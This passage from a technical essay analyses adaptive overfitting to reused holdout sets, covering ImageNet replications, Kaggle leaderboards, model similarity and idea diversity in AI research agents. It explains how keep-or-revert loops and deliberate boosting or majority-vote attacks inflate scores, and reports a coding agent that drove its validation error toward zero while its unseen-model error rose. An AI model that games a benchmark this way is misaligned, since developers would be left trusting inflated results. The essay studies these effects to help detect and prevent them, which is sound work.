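Their "progressive" analyst gives more weight to recent answers. If two versions of the analyst start in different states and receive the same answer, the distance between their states shrinks to at most λ times what it was, where λ is below 1, so the influence of any old answer fades. The error after k queries is of order √(K·log k / n), where K is proportional to log(1/(1 − λ))/log(1/λ). K is roughly the number of recent answers that still influence the analyst. If the constant of proportionality is 1, K is about 22 for λ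 = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99, regardless of the number of queries. As λ approaches 1, the bound approaches the fully adaptive one.

A "conservative" analyst does the reverse, settling on a view early and letting each new answer change it less than the one before. If the mechanism adds noise, the error again grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Zrnic and Hardt show that some standard optimisation methods, including gradient descent in various settings, meet these definitions.

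The boosting attack falls outside both because it weights all 1,000 scores equally. An analyst who could remember only the last 20 sheets would get a combined score of about 51.4%.

Research agents probably fit the progressive definition less well than people do, because old results can keep influencing an agent through its log and the edits it has accepted, while a person forgets most of last year's failed experiments. An agent might still resemble a conservative analyst if it settles the main design early and makes only small adjustments later.

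### Overfitting without intent

An analyst can produce the harmful kind of dependence without bad intentions. Hardt illustrates this with Freedman's paradox. A statistician starts with many variables unrelated to the outcome, keeps those that happen to correlate with it, fits a model to them and runs a standard significance test on the same data. The relationship looks convincing because the test doesn't account for how the statistician chose the variables.

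The same thing can happen in a keep-or-revert loop. Suppose an agent starts with one random answer sheet for the 10,000 coin-flip questions, reverses its answers to 100 randomly chosen questions, and keeps the change if the score rises. At first, each edit typically raises or lowers the number of right answers by about 10. Because the agent keeps only the increases, it gains about 4 right answers per attempt on average. The gains shrink as the sheet fits the holdout better, because a random change is then more likely to lower the score. After 1,000 attempts, the score would be about 58%, and the agent would be accepting roughly one edit in 20. That score is close to the result of the deliberate attack, but the agent has only followed a rule that many developers would consider sensible. Accepting only gains of at least half a point, five times the typical effect of one of these edits, would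 prevent almost all of this increase. The Ladder is based on this idea.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an extreme real case, in which a coding agent had to find a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had the results of six models. After each attempt, it learned how well its method predicted each of the six when fitted to the other five. Over 34 candidate methods, this validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

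There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so some subsets will match six scores almost perfectly by chance. The holdout of six models is tiny, though, and so is the test on one more model. The agent had access to the six models' results, so it may also have fitted them directly rather than through the reported errors.

Selecting models by validation score can also cause little overfitting. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), automated searches used validation scores to choose machine learning methods and their settings over 200 iterations. Performance on separate test data improved along with validation performance, and the gap between them stayed small. These searches chose from a limited set of configurations, whereas an agent that writes code can produce almost any model.

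### What would bring an agent close to the worst case

Bertran and colleagues use a result that helps to place an agent between these extremes. If everything that the final model owes to the holdout would fit into a message of b bits, with the code for reading it fixed in advance, then with 95% probability the holdout score is off by at most

√((b·ln 2 + ln 40)/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples, the limit is 2.3 points for 10 bits, 6.0 points for 100 bits and 19 points for 1,000 bits. Ten bits can identify one of 1,024 candidates, so the first figure matches the earlier one for 1,000 fixed models. If an agent makes 1,000 queries but ends up with a recipe it could have picked from a short list, its limit is still near the low end of this range, however adaptive its search was.

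To get near the other end, an agent would have to keep adapting its model to small chance patterns in the holdout. Its candidates would need to differ on many individual examples in ways that have little to do with the right answers. Lowering a learning rate also changes many predictions, but the agent can't choose which ones change. The scores would have to be precise enough to show tiny differences, and the agent would have to accumulate hundreds of them by stacking edits or combining runs.

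Real improvements would also have to be scarce, as they tend to be late in a search.

Feldman and colleagues doubt that a well-intentioned practitioner would carry out their multiclass attacks by accident, because the attacks take some sophistication. But they note that the final step, a vote weighted by earlier scores, closely resembles boosting and other common ways of combining models. An agent that merges its best-scoring runs into an ensemble does something similar, although its runs usually make many of the same mistakes, so chance can raise the ensemble's score much less. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ran a majority-vote attack on language model benchmarks. It was particularly effective when the feedback covered several criteria. They leave open how often ordinary model development runs into this weakness.

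## What years of test-set reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle showed

The best evidence on how ordinary model development affects a test set comes from benchmarks and competitions whose test sets people reused for years. Some researchers collected new test examples and ran old models on them. Others compared the public scores of competition entries with scores the contestants couldn't see. Both found much less adaptive overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

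### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that had been studied intensely for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels. They modelled the new ImageNet test set on the validation set, not the official test set, because most papers had developed and tested their models on the validation set. They then ran a wide range of models from about a decade of research,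 mostly using the developers' published code.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. On top-five accuracy, which measures how often the correct label is among a model's first five guesses, that model lost 6 points, equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

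The drop could have come from sampling error in the new test sets, from adaptive overfitting to the old ones, or from a difference between the old and new populations. Sampling error was only about 1 point either way, far too little. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models with one another. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had inflated their scores, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead it grew. In percentage points, the new accuracy was close to

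- 1.69 × (old accuracy) − 72.7 on CIFAR-10, and
- 1.11 × (old accuracy) − 20.2 on ImageNet.

A model that beat another by 1 point on the old CIFAR-10 test beat it by about 1.7 points on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting was unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, and that the new images were probably slightly harder.

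### What the slope can rule out

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because harder images could produce it even if there were some overfitting. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount but vary just as much, a classifier with accuracy a on the old test will have accuracy

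Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − d)

on the new one. Here d measures the extra difficulty, Φ is the normal probability function used earlier for the boosting attack, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The last column of the table applies this rule with d = 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and d = 0.34 for ImageNet, which fit these models well.

| Model | Old test | New test | Predicted from extra difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
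| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the same increase in difficulty lowers the random-features model's accuracy by 12.6 points and the best model's by 2.9, because a model that is almost always right has few borderline images to get wrong. This difference alone produces a slope well above 1. The better evidence against overfitting is that the best model's accuracy fell no further than the rule predicts. If tuning had inflated its old score by 1 point and left the older models' scores unchanged, the rule would predict 93.2% on the new images, but the model got 95.5%, with a margin of error of about 1 point.

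The evidence against overfitting is slightly weaker for ImageNet. AlexNet, from 2012, did 1.0 point better than the rule predicts and the best model did 0.7 points worse, a pattern that mild overfitting in later models would produce. But these differences are within the margin of error, and a slightly different mix of easy and hard images would have the same effect.

Neither comparison could detect overfitting that affected every model equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require new examples from exactly the same population as the old ones.

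### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

The difficulty of an ImageNet test depends heavily on how its makers filter the photographs. Recht and colleagues measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They built three test sets from the same Flickr pool and removed wrongly labelled images from all of them. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images. It was 3.2 points lower for the set limited to images with frequencies of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher for the set of images with the highest frequencies.

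*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matched set was harder than the original. The matching was meant to make them about equally hard, but it relied on noisy measurements. Suppose 7 out of 10 workers select each of two images, one from Flickr and one from ImageNet. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so the Flickr image probably got a few lucky votes. The ImageNet image had already passed the original filter, so it was more likely unlucky. Pairing the two puts the harder image in the new test. This is the same effect as the winner's curse, except that here luck influenced the choice of test images.

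Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the original measurements the new images averaged slightly higher, at 73% to 71%. They also repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten. The extra noise widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

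They then estimated how the models would have done on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Using the 40-worker measurements directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two corrections for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 and 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The remaining drop could come from adaptive overfitting or from some other difference between the images, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two. Unless the new images were easier in some other respect, adaptive overfitting can explain at most about 5 of the original 11.7 points, and probably much less.

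Replications on other datasets gave similar results. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed test data for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and Engstrom and colleagues count their study among those that found little adaptive overfitting. Researchers who rebuilt the test set of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading-comprehension benchmark, found no evidence of it.

A check on a search-engine leaderboard was less conclusive. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the system that ranked first on 5,793 public searches ranked third or fourth on average on a private set of 45, depending on the measure. With so few private searches, chance could easily have moved the leader down a few places.

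### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the main weakness of these replications. Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants submit predictions for every example without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public scores during the competition, and Kaggle picks the winners by private score. Both parts come from the same population, so if public scores are consistently higher than private ones, adaptive overfitting is the likely cause.

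Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, private accuracy rose almost point for point with public accuracy.

One of the hardest tests was a speech recognition challenge with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. With more than seven times as many submissions as examples, the √(k/n) bound doesn't rule out any amount of overfitting. Yet among the top tenth of submissions, private scores tended to be slightly higher than public ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. In a challenge on insurance purchases with about as many submissions, public scores in the top tenth were higher than private scores, but only by about 1 point. The submission counts somewhat overstate the risk of overfitting, because the submissions came from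 many teams and no single analyst could combine the results of them all.

Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split of the test examples would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In most of the largest competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common in teams' first submissions, which were made before the teams had any feedback. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But the calculation assumes that each submission had its own random split, when all of them shared one. Also, on a very large test, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that some competitions had mild overfitting, typically less than 1 point of accuracy.

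The top tenth is more relevant to a developer who will use an agent's best run, because an average over all submissions includes thousands of weak entries that nobody would deploy. Selection also affects the public ranking, because it shows each contestant's highest public score, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025).

### Where overfitting did appear

In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points in either direction. In five, public scores were too high by more than that. Roelofs and colleagues found something unusual about the test data in each:

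- Three had very small test sets. One had 90 public and 210 private examples, another 400 and 100, and the third 209 of each.
- In a contest on decoding brain activity, about 4,000 test recordings came from only seven people, so they were far from independent.
- In a contest on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers cut long recordings into pieces and put separate pieces in the public and private parts. The two parts differed systematically.

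Similar problems affected outliers among the other 86 competitions. In several, contestants knew which examples were public. In a cancer competition, one team found the test data and its labels on a public website, so the organisers had to run a second stage with new data.

Roelofs and colleagues don't count the five accuracy competitions as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best submissions. That is reasonable if the question is whether people overfit large, well-made tests by reusing them. These competitions matter more for agents, because a developer may well give an agent a validation set of a few hundred examples, or one with many examples from the same few sources. Based on the accuracy competitions, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

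People have also overfitted public leaderboards by pursuing the score directly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge in which almost 2,000 participants tried to detect the Higgs boson in particle-collision data. Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data. This tuning is probably the closest human counterpart to a keep-or-revert loop. But the top scores were close, so falling seven places need not mean a large loss of accuracy.

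Varoquaux's slides *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* report that analysts overfitted the public set in a contest that offered €10,000 in incentives for diagnosing autism from brain images. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, also reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, and therefore grades agents against the private one.

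### Hardt's reading of the record

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the Ladder and worked on the Kaggle study, argues that benchmarks are reliable for ranking models, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his 2025 book on benchmarks. A model's accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. One of his examples is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

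Hardt doesn't think this record guarantees anything about the future. He writes that the field neglected the methodology of benchmarks and "got away with it mostly by sheer luck". He thinks language models make the problem harder because they train on large parts of the internet, and one model's training data may include more material resembling the test than another's. Many language model benchmarks also combine scores from different tasks, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

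Stable rankings are also of limited use to an agent. The replications compared models whose accuracies differed by tens of points, while an agent often has to decide whether an edit that gained 0.2 points is a real improvement. Small differences replicated less well. In the ImageNet experiment of Recht and colleagues, the first-place model led the fourth-place model by 0.4 points on the old test. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and the model that had been fourth ranked first while the former leader ranked third.

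### Which conditions would hold for agents

The last premise of the argument about agents is that whatever kept test-set reuse by humans mostly harmless won't do the same for agents. Several features of the human record could have helped, and not all of them apply to agents.

Kaggle limits each team's daily submissions, and an agent that enters a competition faces the same limit. A developer's own validation set has no limit unless the developer sets one. But submission limits can't explain the ImageNet result, because researchers had the validation images and labels and could score as many models as they could train.

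Researchers learn about other groups' work mainly from papers, which take months to appear and mostly report improvements. Blum and Hardt suggested that the research community therefore behaves roughly as if it were using the Ladder, and Recht and colleagues list this as one possible explanation of their results. An agent usually sees an exact score after every run, including the failures, so it lacks this protection against overfitting unless the developer restricts its feedback.

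The protection may also be weaker on benchmarks that report many scores. Allouah and Duchi attacked language model benchmarks under two kinds of feedback. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its final model ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. That figure rose to 95% when the attacker saw the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, not ordinary development.

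**Large test sets.** The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000. Chen and colleagues studied agents working with benchmarks that averaged about 200 test examples. Developers with enough labelled data can use a larger test set, but it takes longer to run, which is a problem when an agent needs a score every few minutes.

Kaggle contestants know that a hidden private score decides the prize, so they have reason to distrust a rise in the public score that they can't explain. Motl's team shows that this doesn't deter everyone. An agent told only to improve a validation score has no such reason, although its developer could give it one by telling it about a later test and keeping that test out of its reach.

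Recht and colleagues could only re-test published models, mostly ones with working code. Many of these were well known because other groups had used them successfully on other data. A method that worked only on one test set was less likely to survive this selection, so the replications may underestimate how much overfitting occurred. The Kaggle study included every submission made before the deadline and still found little overfitting, so selection can't be the whole explanation for why so little was found. But an agent's winning run usually isn't filtered this way before its developer adopts it.

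Accuracy on the original ImageNet test set rose by 26 points between AlexNet and the best model in the replication. When real improvements are that large, researchers can find them without fitting the noise, and an error of a few tenths of a point hardly matters. By contrast, an agent that starts from a well-tuned recipe may have only a few tenths of a point left to gain.

**Shared recipes.** Recht and colleagues also suggest that researchers tried few truly different models, because almost all of them trained similar networks with similar algorithms on the same data. They found that the networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation, but they had little evidence favoring it over the selective-feedback explanation. Of these conditions, this one seems the most likely to hold for agents. Current agents learned from the papers and code that human researchers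 use, and the short recipes that Bertran and colleagues extracted from their agents' work were mostly familiar choices. An agent that combines many runs, or that its developer pushes towards unusual designs, would have less of this protection.

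## Similar candidates and diverse search

Models from one research agent rarely make independent errors, though most of the earlier calculations of the winner's curse assumed that candidates do. If an agent trained 1,000 models that all got exactly the same examples right, every model would have the same score, and picking the best would add no bias. A thousand models that make nearly the same mistakes are close to this case, so picking the best of them adds less bias than picking the best of a thousand models with independent errors.

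### A formula for similar candidates

Suppose that all candidates have the same population performance and that any two differ in correctness on a share d of the examples. A candidate's score on a holdout of n examples then has two sources of error. The first is common to all candidates and arises because the holdout happens to be easy or hard. It shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and on average it adds nothing to the winner's score. The second is specific to each candidate and is the only source of the winner's curse.

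The size of this second error follows from comparing two candidates. On each example, the difference between their results is 1 or −1 with probability d/2 each and 0 otherwise, so its variance is d. Averaged over n examples, the variance is d/n. Half of that belongs to each candidate, so a candidate's own error has a standard deviation of √(d/(2n)), and the expected bias of the best of k candidates is

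mₖ·√(d/(2n)),

where mₖ is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws.

With 2,000 examples and 1,000 equally good candidates, mₖ is 3.24. If the candidates are right 80% of the time and err independently, two of them differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of examples, and the formula gives the same 2.9 points as before. If they differ on only 4% of examples, the formula gives 1.0 point.

The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same bias:

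| Share of examples on which two candidates differ | Bias of the best of 1,000 | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (independent errors) | 2.9 points | 1,000 |
| 15% | 2.0 points | 46 |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 18 |
| 4% | 1.0 point | 5 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 2 |

With a 4% difference, training 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the effective number only from about 5 to 7.

The common error is still part of every score. In the 4% example it has a standard deviation of 0.84 points, compared with 0.32 for a candidate's own error. The holdout can therefore rank similar models much more precisely than it can measure the accuracy of any one of them.

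The formula assumes the errors are normally distributed, which is less accurate on small tests. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared the bias in real test results with the bias from normal noise with matching correlations. The real bias was typically 60% of the normal value when the comparison used 16 test items in total, and 96% when it used 1,024. The approximation should be good for holdouts of thousands of examples.

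The formula also assumes that every pair of candidates differs equally often, but real candidates tend to come in families of similar ones. Suppose 1,000 candidates form ten families of 100, and two candidates differ on 2% of examples within a family and 16% across families. On 2,000 examples, the bias is about 1.5 points. If all 1,000 belonged to one family, it would be 0.7 points. Using the average difference between pairs in the formula would overestimate the bias at 2.0 points, because additional candidates within a family add little to it.

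### How similar real models are

Mania, Miller and colleagues proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that similarity between models is one reason why years of reuse caused so little overfitting to ImageNet. They defined the similarity of two models as the share of examples that both get right or both get wrong, which is 1 − d, so two models that give different wrong answers to an example count as agreeing on it.

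They measured it for 66 ImageNet models from the replication by Recht and colleagues. Two of these models agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if they had the same accuracies but made independent mistakes, so d was 15% instead of 38%. For 1,000 equally good models with that much overlap, the formula above gives a bias of about 0.4 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, compared with 0.6 for independent errors. Much of the overlap comes from images that are easy or hard for almost every model. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, at least 60 were right on 55.9%, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

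Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet and still be 95% sure that every score was within 1 point of its true value, if they fixed the models in advance. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity, allows 257,397 models. Accounting for the similarity of each pair allows about four times as many. The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest. Real models also share mistakes on the harder images, so Mania and colleagues think the true number is probably even higher.

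A fourfold increase looks modest next to the fall in the effective number of candidates because the guarantee covers the whole error of every score, including the common error, which similarity doesn't reduce. The formula for selection bias leaves out the common error.

Two accurate models agree on most examples even if they are unrelated, because both are usually right. If two models had 96.8% accuracy and independent errors, they would agree on 93.8% of examples. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, an automated search for neural network designs that uses earlier results to choose later ones, on CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed with each other on 97.5% of examples. The 20 designs that the search ranked highest agreed on 97.6%. This is more direct evidence about automated research than the ImageNet comparison, although DARTS chooses from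 a fixed set of network parts and can't write new code.

They left open whether models are as similar outside image classification. Results on tabular data suggest that they can be. At the largest search size that *Winning by Peeking* examined, a formula for independent errors predicted a bias of 1.30 points, but the measured bias was 0.27. The paper attributes the gap mainly to noise that cancels because all candidates are scored on the same test rows. Part of the gap arises because the formula compares the winner with an average candidate, while the measurement compares the winner with the candidate that a separate validation set had picked as best. In a related comparison, the validation and test sets picked equally good models on two-thirds of the datasets, so the difference on those datasets was exactly zero.

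*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) provides a rough estimate for language models. It tested GEPA, a program that has a language model rewrite prompts based on its mistakes. On 100 mathematics problems, the per-problem difference between the final prompt and the original had a standard deviation of 0.231. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the two prompts scored differently on about 5% of the problems, close to the 4% in the example. But both prompts were given to the same language model, so their results should overlap more than those of separately trained models.

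Separately trained language models can also share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. A correlation that high between candidates would roughly halve the selection bias. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

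The noise cancels only if candidates are scored on the same examples. Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight configurations of one language model on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each configuration got its own eight questions, the best score was 18.9 points too high, partly because each configuration answered only an eighth as many questions.

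If a developer had enough data to give every candidate its own 2,000 examples, an agent could not adapt to the quirks of one holdout. But in the 4% example, the selection bias would rise from 1.0 point to 2.9, because the candidates would no longer share sampling errors that cancel when their scores are compared.

### Small edits can add up

Similarity reduces the winner's curse if all the candidates stay close to one another. It isn't enough for each candidate to be close to the one before. In the earlier keep-or-revert example with coin-flip answers, consecutive answer sheets were 99% alike, yet the score climbed to about 58%. By then, the sheet would share little more than half of its answers with the first.

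Mania and colleagues also proved a bound for adaptive queries. If a small enough set of representatives closely covers every model that an analyst might have submitted in response to different scores, the worst-case error from k queries to n examples grows more slowly with k than √(k/n). But for 1,000 queries to 10,000 examples, the error grows with the fourth root of k only if each possible model matches its representatives on all but about two examples in a million. Even then, the theorem allows an error of 34 points. The 97.5% similarity in the DARTS search is far too low to meet this condition, and it describes only models that the search visited. The measurements therefore support the claim that similarity limits how much chance inflates the best candidate's score, but they guarantee much less about overfitting through feedback.

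### Similar ideas and similar predictions

In the formula, models are similar to the extent that they get the same examples right. A research team is more likely to track how similar its ideas are, and one kind of similarity can occur without the other.

Different ideas can lead to similar predictions. The 66 ImageNet models range from AlexNet to much later designs with very different structures, yet they agreed on 85% of images. Models built on the same idea can also differ in their predictions. Viakhirev and colleagues trained 16 classifiers of handwritten digits with one configuration, changing only the random seed, so a count of ideas would have put all 16 in one category. The classifiers' accuracies on the full set of examples differed by up to 2.4 points, so the best and worst must have differed in correctness on at least 2.4% of examples.

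### Measurements of idea diversity in agent teams

Both of Anthropic's 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers measured the diversity of ideas proposed by teams of agents working in parallel. In each study, a language model sorted the proposals into families of methods, and the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the distribution across families, −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of proposals in family i. The entropy is 0 bits if every proposal belongs to one family and 3 bits if proposals are spread evenly over eight.

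Wen and colleagues used 11 families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles, and calculated the entropy across the active agents at each step. They compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the first team started with a different research direction. The second team got no directions, and its agents soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. The first team largely avoided this collapse, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Each condition had only one team, so chance could account for some of the difference.

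The researchers also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. That pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions too, and it led to much worse results in their development runs.

Chen and colleagues tested whether human ideas would keep a team's proposals diverse. Teams of five agents tried to make a small language model more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Some teams got no human idea, some got one shared idea, and some got a different idea for each agent. The researchers ran each type of team seven times, sorted the proposals into eight families and calculated the entropy across families over a moving window of 11 proposals.

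Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, about the level of a window with ten proposals in one family and one in another (0.44 bits). Teams with five ideas did not get better results. Teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

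The strength of the convergence varied by task. Across the study's ten alignment problems, the average entropy was about half its maximum and declined only slightly during a run. On three problems, including privacy violations and hallucination, agents kept exploring different families until the end. On others, they used one method almost exclusively. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

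### Does diversity help discovery?

The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that diverse search helps, while Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely agents explored and how much they improved. But the seeded teams in the second study soon stopped being diverse, because their instructions let agents abandon the human idea after a fair trial. The experiment therefore shows that a diverse start didn't help on that task, but not what would have happened if the teams had stayed diverse.

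Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that with a filter that rejected any proposal a language model found too predictable. On sycophancy, the best method scored higher with the filter than without it, and on power seeking it scored about the same. In a separate behavioural audit, however, the model produced with the filter was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The filter only required each proposal to be novel, so a team could satisfy it by proposing many variants of one unusual idea.

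*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, a benchmark of ordinary machine learning tasks. This correlation may not be causal, since a more capable agent might have both more varied ideas and better results.

Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) directly tested a more diverse search in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*. Their agent wrote many alternative pieces of code for each part of a model, without seeing the data, and a standard tuning algorithm then searched the combinations. On four datasets, this did 1.3% better than tuning the usual settings, while a keep-or-revert agent with the same number of trials did 0.1% worse. They attribute the second result partly to that agent converging on a narrow set of techniques. That agent was also bad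 at tuning numerical settings, so diversity doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods.

### Does diversity make overfitting worse?

A more diverse search can raise the effective number of candidates, which would add luck to the winning score. Whether this is worth it depends on how much the candidates' true quality varies. If d is the fraction of examples on which two models differ, the luck grows only with √d, while the true difference in accuracy can grow in proportion to d. For example, two models that differ on 4% of examples can be at most 4 points apart.

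The table shows the best of 1,000 candidates on 2,000 examples under three assumptions about the search. The last two columns split the winner's lead over the average candidate into real improvement and luck.

| Search | Share of examples on which two candidates differ | Standard deviation of true accuracy | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
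| Diverse, quality varies more | 16% | 0.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Diverse, quality varies no more | 16% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

The reported score in the second row is more inflated than in the first, but the chosen model is much better. In the third row, the new ideas change many predictions without making quality more varied, and the extra noise leads to a slightly worse choice and a more inflated score. A developer who sees only the winning score would conclude that both diverse searches were better than the narrow one.

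There is less evidence that diverse search makes predictions less alike. The most relevant comes from Sergazinov and colleagues, who found that their agent's wider range of code reduced the correlation between the models' predictions. It also made ensembles stronger, as expected if the models shared fewer mistakes. Selecting from the wider range still improved results on separate test data, with an average relative gain of 0.6% over 45 datasets, so the added noise didn't cancel the benefit. However, one model with already carefully tuned settings got 0.8% worse on medium and large classification tasks. The researchers also avoided expanding the range much further because they expected that to cause overfitting on small and medium datasets.

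Their candidates came from a standard tuning algorithm choosing among pieces of agent-written code, so the result may not apply to agents that read each score and plan the next experiment. No one seems to have measured d directly yet for teams like Anthropic's, and it can't be inferred from the entropy figures. A team at 0.4 bits might train models that differ on 2% of examples or on 15%, depending on the data, the random seeds and the details of each method.

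Developers who save each candidate's result on every example can easily count how often two candidates' results differ and put that number into the formula.

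## How many evaluations agents run, compared with people

Research agents query a holdout far faster than most single human teams, but not always faster than a whole community. Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch agent ran about 700 experiments in two days, according to Fortune (2026). A Kaggle team that submits five times a day would need 140 days to make as many queries. In the busiest Kaggle contests, however, all the teams together probably made more than 1,000 submissions a day. The comparison also depends on what one counts.

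### Queries, rounds and bits

The number of training runs is a poor measure of how heavily an agent has used a holdout. A run counts as a query only if the holdout returns a result that could influence the search, so crashed runs don't count, and an average over repeated runs counts only once. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a paper on software for running research agents, one agent ran about 90 screening experiments and validated 19 records. Each record was the average of eight training runs, so the agent used about 240 runs to test at most 109 recipes.

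Runs scored on other holdouts don't count either. The 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues covered ten alignment problems, each with its own benchmarks, and only about 150 methods addressed any one problem. The study also used a fixed set of 700 questions to check whether methods from any of the runs had damaged a model's general abilities. All 1,601 methods may have been tested on those questions, but each time the agents learned only whether the method had passed.

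The number of rounds of adaptivity can differ from the number of runs, because runs that start together make up a single round. A hundred consecutive runs can make up a hundred rounds.

Each answer also reveals limited information. A score on n right-or-wrong examples has n + 1 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is 7.7 bits for 200 examples and 13.3 for 10,000. A decision to keep or revert a change reveals at most one bit, and much less if nearly all changes fail. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in about 700 experiments. Learning only which experiments those were would provide about 130 bits, or 0.19 per experiment. The agent received more than that because it saw every score.

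The agents in the alignment study got more information than that from each query. The evaluator returned a separate result for each of three to five benchmarks, plus the pass or fail verdict. With 200 right-or-wrong examples per benchmark, one query could reveal up to 24 bits for three benchmarks and up to 39 bits for five.

### Kaggle teams and research communities

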